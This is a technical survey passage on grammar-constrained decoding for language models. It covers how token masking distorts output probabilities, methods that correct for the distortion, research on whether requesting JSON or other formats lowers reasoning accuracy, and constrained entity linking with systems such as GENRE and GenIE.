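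One problem is to count the even and odd palindromes up to n. Without the filter, the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which is legal TypeScript. With the filter, the model could write `is` but not the rest of the name, so it wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program had correct types but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same substitution made the model loop until it ran out of tokens. The filter would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without it.

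To separate the effect of missing rules from the effect of masking in general, Biagiola and colleagues wrote a complete grammar for TOML, a simple configuration file format, and then removed one feature at a time. The table shows the share of documents that exactly matched the reference.

| Model | No mask | Complete grammar | Comments forbidden | Space before "=" forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
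| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar greatly helped the small model, because about 40% of its unconstrained outputs had errors, and did not harm the largest model. Forbidding a single optional space was much worse than forbidding comments, although any TOML document can be written without that space. The models evidently usually write `name = value`, which the mask blocks on every line.

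The fall to 1.9% reflects unfinished documents rather than wrong content, because about 97% of the largest model's documents in that condition hit a limit, nearly always the 60-second one. A program that waits longer might do better. Still, a developer can avoid most of this risk by running the filter on outputs already known to be correct and counting how many it rejects.

### Estimating where a token leads

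Even a complete mask can reverse a ranking, as it does with the two cities. An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from that token, would finish with a valid output. Park and colleagues call this chance the expected future grammaticality. It is 0.1 after `New` and 0.9 after `Trenton`, so the weights of the two tokens become 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which are in the right ratio. Masking in effect treats both chances as 1. Practical methods estimate the chance, because computing it exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and real text has far too many.

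Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking, records how much probability the mask blocks, and uses that record to adjust later samples. After generating "New York", it lowers from 1 to 0.1 its estimate of the probability that the model will continue `New` validly. On the next attempt, `Trenton` has a probability of 0.4/(0.06 + 0.4), or 0.87, and after one sample of each city the estimates are exact. However, the first sample is no better than one from ordinary masking, and a real grammar has far more than two branches.

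In their experiments, Mistral-7B generated 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, most of which called for a short program that met a formal specification. ASAp's probabilities usually ended up closer to the conditional ones than masking's did, but the effect on correctness was mixed. ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples on one string problem, where masking produced 12, but only 69 on another, where masking produced 363. ASAp solved just one problem that masking never solved, and on some problems it had barely improved after 2,000 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow because it has to encounter each kind of error before it can account for it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the output.

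### Running several outputs side by side

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the probabilities within one request by generating several outputs in parallel. In the version described in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025), the software adds one token at a time to each output under the mask and multiplies that output's weight by the total probability the model gave to the tokens the mask allowed at that step. From time to time, it drops outputs with low weights and copies those with high weights.

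With ten outputs, about six would start with `New` and four with `Trenton`. Each of the six gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the four gets 0.9, for totals of 0.6 and 3.6. "Trenton" then has 86% of the total weight, as it should. Computing the weights takes almost no extra work, since the engine has to add up the allowed probability anyway, but the model has to generate all ten outputs.

Loula and colleagues measured the effect of this correction alone, before any copying and dropping. When Llama 3.1 8B turned questions into database queries, the correction raised its accuracy from 55.9% under masking to 59.7%. For molecules, it raised a drug-likeness score from 0.19 to 0.23, and for descriptions of a planning goal it made no significant difference. They call these gains modest and suggest that masking distorts the model's output less on such tasks than in ordinary prose.

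The full method scored much higher, with 62.0% on queries, 0.58 on molecules and 41.9% on planning goals, where masking alone got 8.6%. It also raised the accuracy of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, on Python data-science problems from 21.3% to 40.7%. The full method includes checks that are too slow to apply to every possible token, such as running the unfinished Python program to see whether it crashes. Much of the improvement comes from the extra information these checks provide, so the improvement should not count as evidence of how much harm masking does.

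### Checking only the tokens that come up

Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) also address slow checks in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. Their software draws one token from the model's distribution and checks only that token. If the token is invalid, it removes the token and draws again. The final choice has the same probabilities as under a full mask, but most steps need only two or three checks instead of more than 100,000. On a text pattern-matching task, this took 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 6.91 seconds for checking the whole vocabulary.

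The shortcut leaves the total allowed probability unknown, and sequential Monte Carlo needs that number for its weights. The software therefore keeps drawing until it has accepted a second token, which it uses only for an estimate:

Ẑ = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

Here ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. After `New`, the true value is 0.1. The estimate is 1 if the software draws "York" twice (probability 0.01), 0.5 if it draws "York" and then "Jersey" (probability 0.09), and 0.05 if it draws "Jersey" first (probability 0.90). The average is exactly 0.1, so the estimate is unbiased, which is good enough for the weights.

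The table compares the methods on five tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. Masking generated one output per problem, discarding generated ten and kept the valid ones, and the corrected method generated five. The molecule row gives a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1, and the other rows give accuracy.

| Task | Free generation | Masking | Discarding invalid outputs | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
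| JSON that fits a schema | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Planning goals | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 52.8% |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.568 |
| Text patterns | 57.0% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 99.0% |

The correction helped on the first three tasks but not on the last two. For molecules and patterns, the check on each token was exact, accepting a token only if a valid ending still existed. On the JSON task, accuracy means validity, and masking reached only 78.1% because the checker detected some schema violations too late. Part of the correction's gain there comes from escaping partial outputs with no valid ending, which a better engine would never have produced. The correction also raised the time for a database query from 1.07 seconds with masking alone to 5.33 seconds.

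### Revising, going back and learning the correction

Another family of methods generates a complete output and then revises it. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps in which each depends only on the one before. At each step, the software cuts the current output at a random point and the model rewrites the rest under the mask. The software then accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is under the model without the mask and how likely masking is to produce it.

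In the simplest variant, every step rewrites the whole output. The software always accepts a move from "New York" to "Trenton", but accepts the reverse move only one time in nine. The probability of "Trenton" rises from 0.40 to 0.61 after one step and to 0.86 after ten. Every intermediate version is valid, so the developer can stop after any step, but ten steps can require up to ten more generations.

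Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested the method on fuzzing, in which programmers look for bugs by feeding a program many varied inputs. Fuzzing suits the method because it depends on variety rather than on one right answer. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 100 starting inputs for each method, and a standard fuzzer ran on them for an hour. With inputs from masking, the fuzzer reached 28.3% of the branches in the code of the SQLite database, compared with 29.9% with inputs from ASAp and 33.7% with those from the best Markov chain. For a program that reads XML, the figures were 10.7%, 11.1% and 12.8%. But among the three variants of the chain, those closer to the conditional distribution reached slightly fewer branches, so closeness to that distribution cannot fully explain the improvement over masking.

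*AdapTrack* (2025) instead backtracks during generation, and is more likely to do so when the mask has blocked more probability. In the simplest version, the software would restart with probability 0.9 after `New` and 0.1 after `Trenton`, which gives exactly the conditional distribution. The paper proves that its method follows the model's intended distribution, and tests it on general code-generation benchmarks, small specialised languages and two purpose-built datasets.

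All of these methods repeat their extra work for each request. Sequential Monte Carlo generates its outputs in parallel but needs more memory, while ASAp and Markov chains run in sequence and can stop when time runs out (Princis et al., 2025, *TreeCoder*).

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier once per grammar to predict, from the parser's state and the next token, whether the output will be valid. The training data are 1,000 outputs that the model wrote without a mask, each labeled valid or invalid. During masking, the method multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's prediction. On grammars for bit-vector formulas and database queries, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the conditional one than masking alone did, by a standard measure of divergence. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking alone,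 while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

The study measures closeness and speed, but not whether the answers are more often correct. The classifier also needs valid examples to learn from. In Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' SQLite task, only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs were valid, and at that rate 1,000 samples would contain about four valid ones.

Training can also build the correction into the model's weights. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model on outputs it generates under the mask. The reward is higher if the original model assigns the output a high probability given the input, and also if it could reconstruct the input from the output. On sign-language glosses, document classification and the labelling of names, Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters scored an average of 9.8 points higher than with masking that always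 takes the top token. On two of these three tasks, they matched or beat sampling methods that generate ten times as much text. But the training optimises more than agreement with the conditional distribution, so the 9.8-point gain doesn't measure how much masking had distorted the output.

### Discarding invalid outputs instead of forbidding them

The oldest correction is rejection sampling, which discards invalid outputs and samples again. It gives the exact conditional distribution without a special engine, and the average number of attempts depends only on the validity rate. A model with 95% valid outputs needs 1.05 attempts, but the SQLite task would need about 250.

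Research on molecules offers a reason to discard invalid output rather than prevent it. SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text, and language models trained on it sometimes produce strings that match no possible molecule. In *Invalid SMILES Are Beneficial Rather Than Detrimental to Chemical Language Models* (2024), Skinnider found that the models tended to give these invalid strings low probabilities, so discarding them removed many of the poorer samples. With invalid strings filtered out, models trained on SMILES outperformed models trained on a notation in which every string is a valid molecule.

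In the city example, "New Jersey" likewise shows that the output went wrong at its first token. If it is discarded and the model samples again, the new output could start with `Trenton`, whereas masking turns "New Jersey" into "New York".

Skinnider's models generated molecules without an input to be faithful to, so a discarded string could be replaced with a new sample. A system that extracts records must return something for each document, and discarding invalid output may leave it with nothing to return. The study also compared discarding with using a different notation, rather than with masking tokens in the same model.

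Lipkin and colleagues' table compares discarding with masking more directly. Discarding scored higher on database queries and JSON, much lower on text patterns, and slightly lower on molecules, though the margins of error for molecules overlap. Even with ten attempts per problem, discarding failed to produce a valid record for about 15% of the JSON requests.

A developer can also combine the two by generating freely first and masking only if the result is invalid, which still guarantees valid output. The probability of "Trenton" is then 0.36 + 0.58 × 0.40, or 0.59, with one free attempt and 0.70 with two.

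## Does asking for a structured answer make the answer worse?

Asking for a structured answer sometimes makes the answer worse. Smaller models usually get more mathematics and logic problems wrong when they reason inside a JSON record than when they reason in plain text. Most of that loss disappears if they finish reasoning before they start formatting. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how large the loss is, and about whether the request for a format or the mask causes it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they score answers that a program cannot read.

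### The first reports of a loss

Tam, Wu and colleagues started the dispute with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). They compared plain-text answers with answers in JSON, XML and YAML, and found that imposing a format lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, with larger drops under stricter constraints. Later papers reuse two of their tasks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Last Letter (joining the last letters of several names). Accuracy on Last Letter fell partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to help.

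The same year, dottxt, the company that maintains the Outlines engine, replied that the structured and free-text prompts differed in more than format. When it reran the comparison with Llama 3 8B, structured output did slightly better than free text. The company had a commercial interest in that result, but *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) later found other mistakes in the original prompts. For a puzzle with seven options, two of the prompts told the model to pick one of "four choices", and some worked examples for the same puzzle came from an unrelated quiz. These mistakes make the size of the reported losses hard to trust, though they do not show that the true loss is zero.

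Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues gave a theoretical reason in *CRANE* (2025) to expect structured answers to be worse. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it needs to write out intermediate steps to solve harder problems. They proved that if a grammar permits only a finite set of outputs and leaves no room for such steps, the model can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can handle. The proof does not cover a JSON record with an open-ended text field, where the model can write any number of steps. Their method lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between special delimiters. On symbolic mathematics and logic problems, it raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

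The effect may also depend on how the model was trained. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, RANLP 2025) compared base models, which have only been pre-trained, with instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow requests. Constrained decoding often helped the base models. It often hurt the instruction-tuned models on generation tasks but made little difference on classification tasks. Schall and de Melo attribute the harm to the constraint pushing instruction-tuned models out of the conversational style they have learned and into wording to which they assign lower probability.

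### Separating the request from the mask

None of this shows whether the damage comes from the prompt or the mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two by running the same prompt requesting a format with and without constrained decoding. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The prompts asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, using templates with a place for reasoning before the answer. The table gives average accuracy in plain text and the change, in percentage points, under each condition.

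| Model | Plain text | Format requested | Format requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Across the six open-weight models, the request lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and the mask lowered them by a further 1.6, when the prompt contained both the grammar and worked examples. Lee and colleagues also compared each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format separately. They found statistically significant effects in 39 combinations. In 36 of these, the effect appeared with the request alone, and in the other three it appeared only with the mask. Most of the loss remained whether or not the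 prompt included the grammar or the examples.

Masking lowered scores by more than the 1.6-point average in the most common case, mathematics in JSON. There, the six models lost 6.6 points without the mask and 11.0 with it, averaged over all versions of the prompt. Masking therefore accounted for about four points of the loss, less than the request for JSON did.

Three newer closed models did no worse when asked for a structured answer, but GPT-5.4-nano's scores collapsed when the mask enforced a format other than JSON. Its mathematics score in XML fell by 59 points. Instead of calculating, it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." On one of these prompts, it scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output in JSON and that the skill did not transfer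 to other grammars.

Lee and colleagues found that prose also got worse when they asked for it in LaTeX. A language model judge scored Qwen3-8B's essays and similar texts 13.7 points lower in LaTeX than in plain text. The judge might simply have disliked the markup, so they removed it and had the judge score the prose alone. The score was still 10.1 points lower than for plain text.

### Less room to reason

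One likely cause is that a requested format changes how much reasoning the model writes. In *The Format Tax*, 71% of structured outputs were shorter than the plain-text answers to the same questions, and the median difference across all pairs was a reduction of 162 tokens. About a quarter of the questions that a model answered correctly in plain text were answered incorrectly in a structured format, with or without the mask. The share exceeded 40% where the format shortened or lengthened the output most. Some of these errors would have happened anyway, because the models sampled at random and answered each question once. Random sampling does not explain why the errors were more common where the length changed most, but harder questions might also be more common there.

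Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, looked for losses in closed models on a harder task, using 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition set. The JSON prompt asked for a restatement of the problem, the known values, an approach, steps with verification, and an answer. Because this prompt was much longer than an ordinary one, Fan added a control that asked for the same content in prose. None of the runs used a grammar mask.

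| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The token limit is the main reason Haiku lost 36 points in Fan's test but none in *The Format Tax*. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens, and Haiku ran out in 49% of its JSON responses. With 8,192 tokens, the limit Lee and colleagues used, it scored 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its plain-text score. A developer who sees a large loss under a format should therefore check for truncated outputs before blaming the format.

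GPT-4o-mini never ran out of tokens, and a larger token limit barely helped. Fan suggests that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so models with capacity to spare lose nothing. The errors partly fit that idea. Of 81 answers from Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that were right in plain text but wrong in JSON, 30 left out part of the reasoning. But the errors would also fit a simpler explanation, that the template prompts models to write less reasoning whatever their capacity.

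Sonnet's apparent immunity is also uncertain. In a related experiment with the same detailed JSON prompt, Sonnet scored 93%, but it scored 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test later. Fan attributes the change to the provider's service because Sonnet's scores with the other prompts stayed stable.

Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Ten answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, a difference that would arise by chance about 9% of the time. On graduate science questions, Opus lost 4.0 points, which is also not significant alone. The combined loss is significant (p = 0.024), but Fan decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, the loss on AIME shrank to 2.3 points. These results suggest that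 asking for a structured answer may make even frontier models less accurate, but they do not establish it.

### When an unreadable answer counts as wrong

*Constrained Decoding*, the paper with the no-harm theorem, suggests that masking can improve answers. In results reported in October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran open-weight models on identical prompts with and without masks. Masked generation matched or beat free generation in every comparison on GSM8K and Last Letter. With reasoning inside JSON, masking raised Gemma 2 9B's GSM8K score from 0% to 86.7%.

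Masking does not teach a model arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it did not follow the required format, even when a person could read it. For example, they rejected a correct JSON record if the model had wrapped it in the code markers that chat models often add. Only 0.2% of Gemma's unmasked answers passed. When an output did not parse, Lee and colleagues instead looked for the answer by other means.

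If scoring explains the disagreement, masking should have little effect on the answers that a program can read. A rough test is to divide each model's accuracy by its share of readable answers. The table shows the results for four models on GSM8K, with reasoning inside JSON.

| Model | Readable, no mask | Right, no mask | Right, masked | Right among readable, no mask | Right among readable, masked |
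|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.7% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.5% | 17.6% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 82.2% | 61.0% | 69.9% | 74.2% | 79.1% |

For the two 8-billion-parameter models, gains of about 30 points shrink to half a point or less. For the two smallest models, gains of a few points remain. The mask in this experiment also restricted the answer to a whole number, so answers such as "28.00" became "28", which the scoring program could match.

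The effect of enforcing a format is easier to isolate in a harder version of Last Letter, with eight names, because Nguyen and colleagues also tested a mask that enforced only the format. For the five models that already wrote readable JSON at least 93% of the time, this mask changed accuracy by at most 0.5 points.

The same reasoning works in the other direction. In *The Format Tax*, 55.7% of the open-weight models' outputs were valid without a mask and 92.2% were valid with one. Lenient scoring gave 57.3% accuracy without the mask and 55.7% with it. If right answers were equally common among valid and invalid outputs, strict scoring would reverse the ranking, giving about 32% without the mask and 51% with it. For Olmo3-7B, the reversal does not depend on that assumption. Only 39.3% of its unmasked outputs were valid, so its strict accuracy without the mask could not exceed 39.3%, while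 its strict accuracy with the mask would be at least 52%.

Strict scoring makes sense when another program will use the output directly, and lenient scoring when the aim is to find out whether the model solved the problem. Even lenient scoring can miss right answers. Lee and colleagues first scored the mathematics answers with fixed matching rules and measured an average loss of 10.1 points. When a language model judged whether the answers were equivalent, the loss fell to 6.6 points, so about a third of the original loss had come from the scoring program.

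In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026), whether masking looks harmless again depends on the scoring rule. The paper tested six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on 500 competition problems. When scoring required both a right answer and a valid record, prompting alone averaged 27.6% and masking 29.0%. When only the answer counted, a plain prompt averaged 51.8%, a prompt that described the JSON schema 48.7%, and the same schema prompt with a mask 29.0%.

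But the mask lowered answer-only scores by nearly 20 points, compared with about four in *The Format Tax* for mathematics in JSON. Scoring rules for invalid records can't explain that difference, because both studies gave credit for right answers outside valid records. The no-harm theorem doesn't rule out such a loss, because it applies only when the reasoning stays fixed, and here the model had to reason inside the record. The difference may come from the older models Reddy and colleagues used, or from their schema, which split the reasoning into a list of steps. Their scoring may also have missed right answers written as JSON text. Nobody has tested these possibilities separately.

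Some of the gains in *Constrained Decoding* came from a mask that contained information about the answer. For Last Letter with four names, the mask allowed exactly four letters. One model worked out the letters o, y, a and a correctly but then wrote "oya", and the mask made it add the missing letter. Rules like this raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points over a format-only mask. They are useful wherever a developer knows the form of the answer, such as the length of a postcode, but the gains from them are not evidence that JSON itself improves reasoning.

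### Reasoning before formatting

The simplest fix is to add a text field for reasoning before the answer. On Fan's competition problems, GPT-4o scored 56.3% in plain text, 17.0% when the record had only an answer field, and 58.7% when a single reasoning field was added. With the detailed template, which has more fields, it scored 42.3%. Function calling can be even worse, because a model that must call a function immediately may write only the arguments. GPT-4o-mini scored 10% that way, compared with 60% in plain text.

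A reasoning field does not always prevent losses, as *The Format Tax* shows. Lee and colleagues therefore tried two passes. The model first answers in plain text, without being told about any format, and a second call rewrites the answer in the required format. Compared with a single pass, this significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Qwen3-32B's losses of 6 to 7 points became gains of 1 to 2. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B ended up 7 points above its plain-text score. Copying an answer into a template should not make it more accurate, so the second call probably also completed or corrected some answers.

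Built-in thinking, where the model reasons in a scratchpad before its visible answer, gained 9.2 points on average but was riskier, significantly improving 43 combinations and worsening 11. Two passes roughly double the number of tokens, but they recovered about half of Qwen3-8B's loss in writing quality, while thinking did not help with that loss.

*Thinking Before Constraining* describes In-Writing, a method that does the same job in one call. The model reasons without a mask until it is about to end its answer. The software then intercepts the end marker, switches on the mask and has the model write a short JSON record, which adds 5 to 20 tokens. When an opening brace could also switch on the mask, braces often did so in the middle of a calculation, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by more than 30% compared with waiting for the end marker.

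On some tasks, In-Writing far outscored plain text containing identical reasoning. In a puzzle about people swapping objects, Llama 3 8B scored 1% in plain text and 39.2% with In-Writing. Random guessing among the seven options would score 14%, so the plain-text score mostly reflects the scoring program's failure to find answers. *Thinking Before Constraining* also reports gains of up to 32% over CRANE, but the scores are not directly comparable, because the paper uses hand-checked results for In-Writing and takes CRANE's scores from the CRANE paper.

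Results from *Constrained Decoding* allow a fairer comparison of three fixes because all three used masks for the final record. The two-pass method used the larger Qwen3-32B for its second pass.

| Model and task | Reasoning field in JSON | Two passes | In-Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 63.4% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 90.9% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 2.0% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
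| Qwen3-1.7B, Last Letter | 9.8% | 68.9% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Last Letter | 79.6% | 73.5% | 76.4% |

Free reasoning was far better for the small Qwen model and for Llama 3 8B on Last Letter, but made little difference or did slightly worse with Qwen3-8B. Length is again a plausible reason, since on Last Letter Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 73 tokens when it reasoned inside JSON and 157 with In-Writing.

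Reddy and colleagues' method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, also uses two passes. The model writes a free draft, and then writes the record under a mask with the draft in its context. They justify this with the total probability α that the model gives to the allowed tokens at each step. They measure the distortion from masking as the average, over outputs, of

log(1/α₁) + log(1/α₂) + … + log(1/αₘ)

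If the model is likely to begin with "The answer is" and gives an opening brace a probability of 0.01, that brace adds 4.6 to the sum. A draft that already states the answer makes the brace more likely, and if α rises to 0.9, the brace adds only 0.1. For Llama 3.2 1B, drafting raised the average α from 0.46 to 0.82. But the sum is an imperfect measure of harm, because a brace that every valid record must contain adds to it without favouring any answer.

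On school mathematics, the 1-billion-parameter model rose from 15.2% with masking alone to 39.0% with drafting, and the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 86.4% to 95.2%. Part of the gain comes from the additional tokens that drafting uses. On competition problems, drafting gained the 1.5-billion-parameter model 23 points without a shared token limit, but only 3.4 points when each method had 600 tokens in total.

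Converting the drafts to JSON also lost correct answers. In the four models for which Reddy and colleagues report what happened to the drafts, between 16% and 27% of correct drafts became wrong or invalid records, while wrong drafts almost never became correct ones. In a real system, it would be sensible to compare each record with its draft before discarding the draft.

### Structured self-criticism

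Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, imposed a format on a model's diagnosis of its own mistakes. Qwen3-8B answered questions that required facts from several paragraphs. After each failure, it wrote a note on what had gone wrong and tried again, up to five times. The note was free text in one condition, while in the other a mask forced the model to choose one of five error types and add a correction rule.

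Accuracy fell from 50% with free notes to 38% with structured ones. In the first round, the model gave the formatting of its answer as the problem in 96 of 100 cases, and in 58 cases it repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. Zhou calls this "structure snowballing".

The evidence for a general effect is weak. Zhou chose the 100 questions based on the free-text method's earlier results, and that method had eventually solved 55 of them, which favours it. The difference also narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). Zhou notes that the system used strict text matching, so formatting may really have caused some of the failures. The result is still a useful warning about fixed lists of diagnoses. If one option is nearly always defensible, a model can choose it every time, and then the note doesn't help.

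### From mathematics to parsing and extraction

A model can give the same answer to a mathematics problem in JSON or in plain text, so the difference between the two scores measures how much the format lowers performance. This comparison is not possible in parsing, because the tree is itself the answer and has no plain-text version. Lee and colleagues say that their results should not be extended to constraints that help to define a correct output, and they expect smaller effects on simple extraction.

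Of the tasks in these papers, FOLIO is the closest to parsing. The model must translate English statements into formal logic so that a theorem prover can test a conclusion. Reddy and colleagues tested this task under strict scoring.

| Model | Prompt only | Masked | Draft, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0% | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 19.7% | 31.5% |
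| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 18.7% | 25.6% |

Here masking raised usable output from almost none to some. Drafting helped the two larger models, but the smaller ones gained only a few problems, as the percentages imply a test set of about 200. *The Format Tax* also cites Raspanti and colleagues (2025), who found that constrained decoding improved logical parsing by preventing malformed output.

For extraction, the evidence from earlier sections suggests that structured output does little harm to values a model can copy. Enforcing the schema barely changed accuracy among valid records in Singh and colleagues' test, though one model lost some correct records in Tenckhoff and colleagues' test. Neither test measured the effect of requesting JSON itself, because every condition asked for a record.

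The mathematics results probably apply best to fields that a model has to work out, such as an invoice total that the document doesn't state or a date given as "three weeks after delivery". A short reasoning field before such a value is a precaution that adds few tokens. Free-form reasoning about every field would add many more to a record that is already thousands of tokens long, and a second pass would add another chance to copy a value wrongly.

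The wording of the permitted values also affects accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but in one condition the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%. Such a mismatch between prompt and mask can easily occur when different people write the prompt and the schema.

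## Can constraints stop a model from inventing names?

A constraint can stop a model from inventing names if the engine enforcing it has a complete list of real names, such as the article titles of an encyclopedia or the columns of a database. The model can still pick the wrong name from the list. When the prompt includes the database schema, most of the model's wrong answers seem to come from queries that use only real names.

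### A tree of six million names

In *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020) built a prefix tree from the titles of about six million Wikipedia articles. Their system, GENRE, performs entity disambiguation. Given a text with one marked phrase, the mention, it writes the title of the article the phrase refers to.

The paper's example tree holds three titles: "English language", "English literature" and "France". Suppose a text reads "Chaucer enriched English letters" and the mention is "English letters". Here is how GENRE would go through the tree, with made-up probabilities.

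| Title so far | Allowed tokens | A blocked token |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `English` (0.90), `France` (0.01) | `Chaucer` (0.05) |
| `English` | `literature` (0.30), `language` (0.10) | `letters` (0.50) |
| `English literature` | the end marker (0.90) | `in` (0.04) |

Without the tree, the model would probably copy "English letters" from the text, but no article has that title. The tree has only two branches after `English`, so the model must continue with `literature` or `language`.

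Unlike the usual masking loop, GENRE doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities after blocking the forbidden tokens, so "English literature" keeps its unconstrained probability of 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.90, or 0.24. GENRE also uses beam search, which extends several partial outputs at once (here ten) and keeps the most probable ones. It then ranks the finished titles by their unscaled scores, with an adjustment for length. In the earlier example with two cities, GENRE would correctly rank "Trenton" (0.36) above "New York" (0.06), whereas ordinary masking reversed them. De Cao and colleagues tried both versions and found that GENRE worked better without rescaling.

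The tree takes up about 600 megabytes, and a developer can add a new entity by inserting its title. To test this, the researchers collected 50 articles that Wikipedia's editors created after the training data ended. GENRE found the right title for all 19 mentions that matched their titles exactly, and for 14 of the other 31.

GENRE works partly because of the tree and partly because it writes titles. When the researchers trained the model to write numerical identifiers instead, its accuracy on one test set fell from 88.8% to 68.5%. Unlike an arbitrary number, a title contains words that the model can relate to the text.

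*GenIE* (Josifoski, De Cao and colleagues, 2021) extended the method from single names to facts. Its task is closed information extraction, in which a system reads a text and writes down every fact in it as a triplet of subject, relation and object. All the names must come from a knowledge base, whereas in open information extraction the triplets are free text (*Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, 2023).

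With 5.9 million entities and 857 relations, there are about 3 × 10¹⁶ possible triplets, far too many to store in one tree. GenIE therefore applies constraints at two levels. The outer level enforces the order of subject, relation and object. The inner level uses a tree of entity names for the subject and object, and a tree of relation names for the relation.

Every name in the output then exists, but the trees do not ensure that the names belong together. They would allow the triplet (Asia, date of birth, English literature). On its largest test set, GenIE reached an F1 of 68 over all facts, but only 34 when each relation counted equally, because it did much worse on relations with few training examples.

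### Choosing among a mention's candidates

A tree of all titles still allows millions of titles that have nothing to do with the text. A stricter constraint takes the input into account. GENRE does this when it has to find the mentions as well as link them. The model rewrites the text and adds links as it goes:

```
In 1503, [Leonardo](Leonardo da Vinci) began painting the [Mona Lisa](Mona Lisa).
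```

Outside a link, the model may only copy the next input token or open a square bracket. Inside the round brackets, it must follow the tree of titles. These constraints prevent the model from changing the text, but it can still link a mention to the wrong article.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* turned this idea into a general method, the input-dependent grammar. The paper lists grammars for 14 language tasks, and 13 of them have to be different for each input. The rule for entity disambiguation is

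S → ℓ m [α] r

Here S is the whole output, m is the mention, and ℓ and r are the text to its left and right. The symbol α stands for a choice among the candidates for that mention. For the paper's example sentence about two types of electricity, DC and AC, the rule might look like this (the second and third candidates are illustrative):

```
S → "There are two types of electricity: DC [" α "] and AC"
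α → "Direct current" | "Washington, D.C." | "DC Comics"
```

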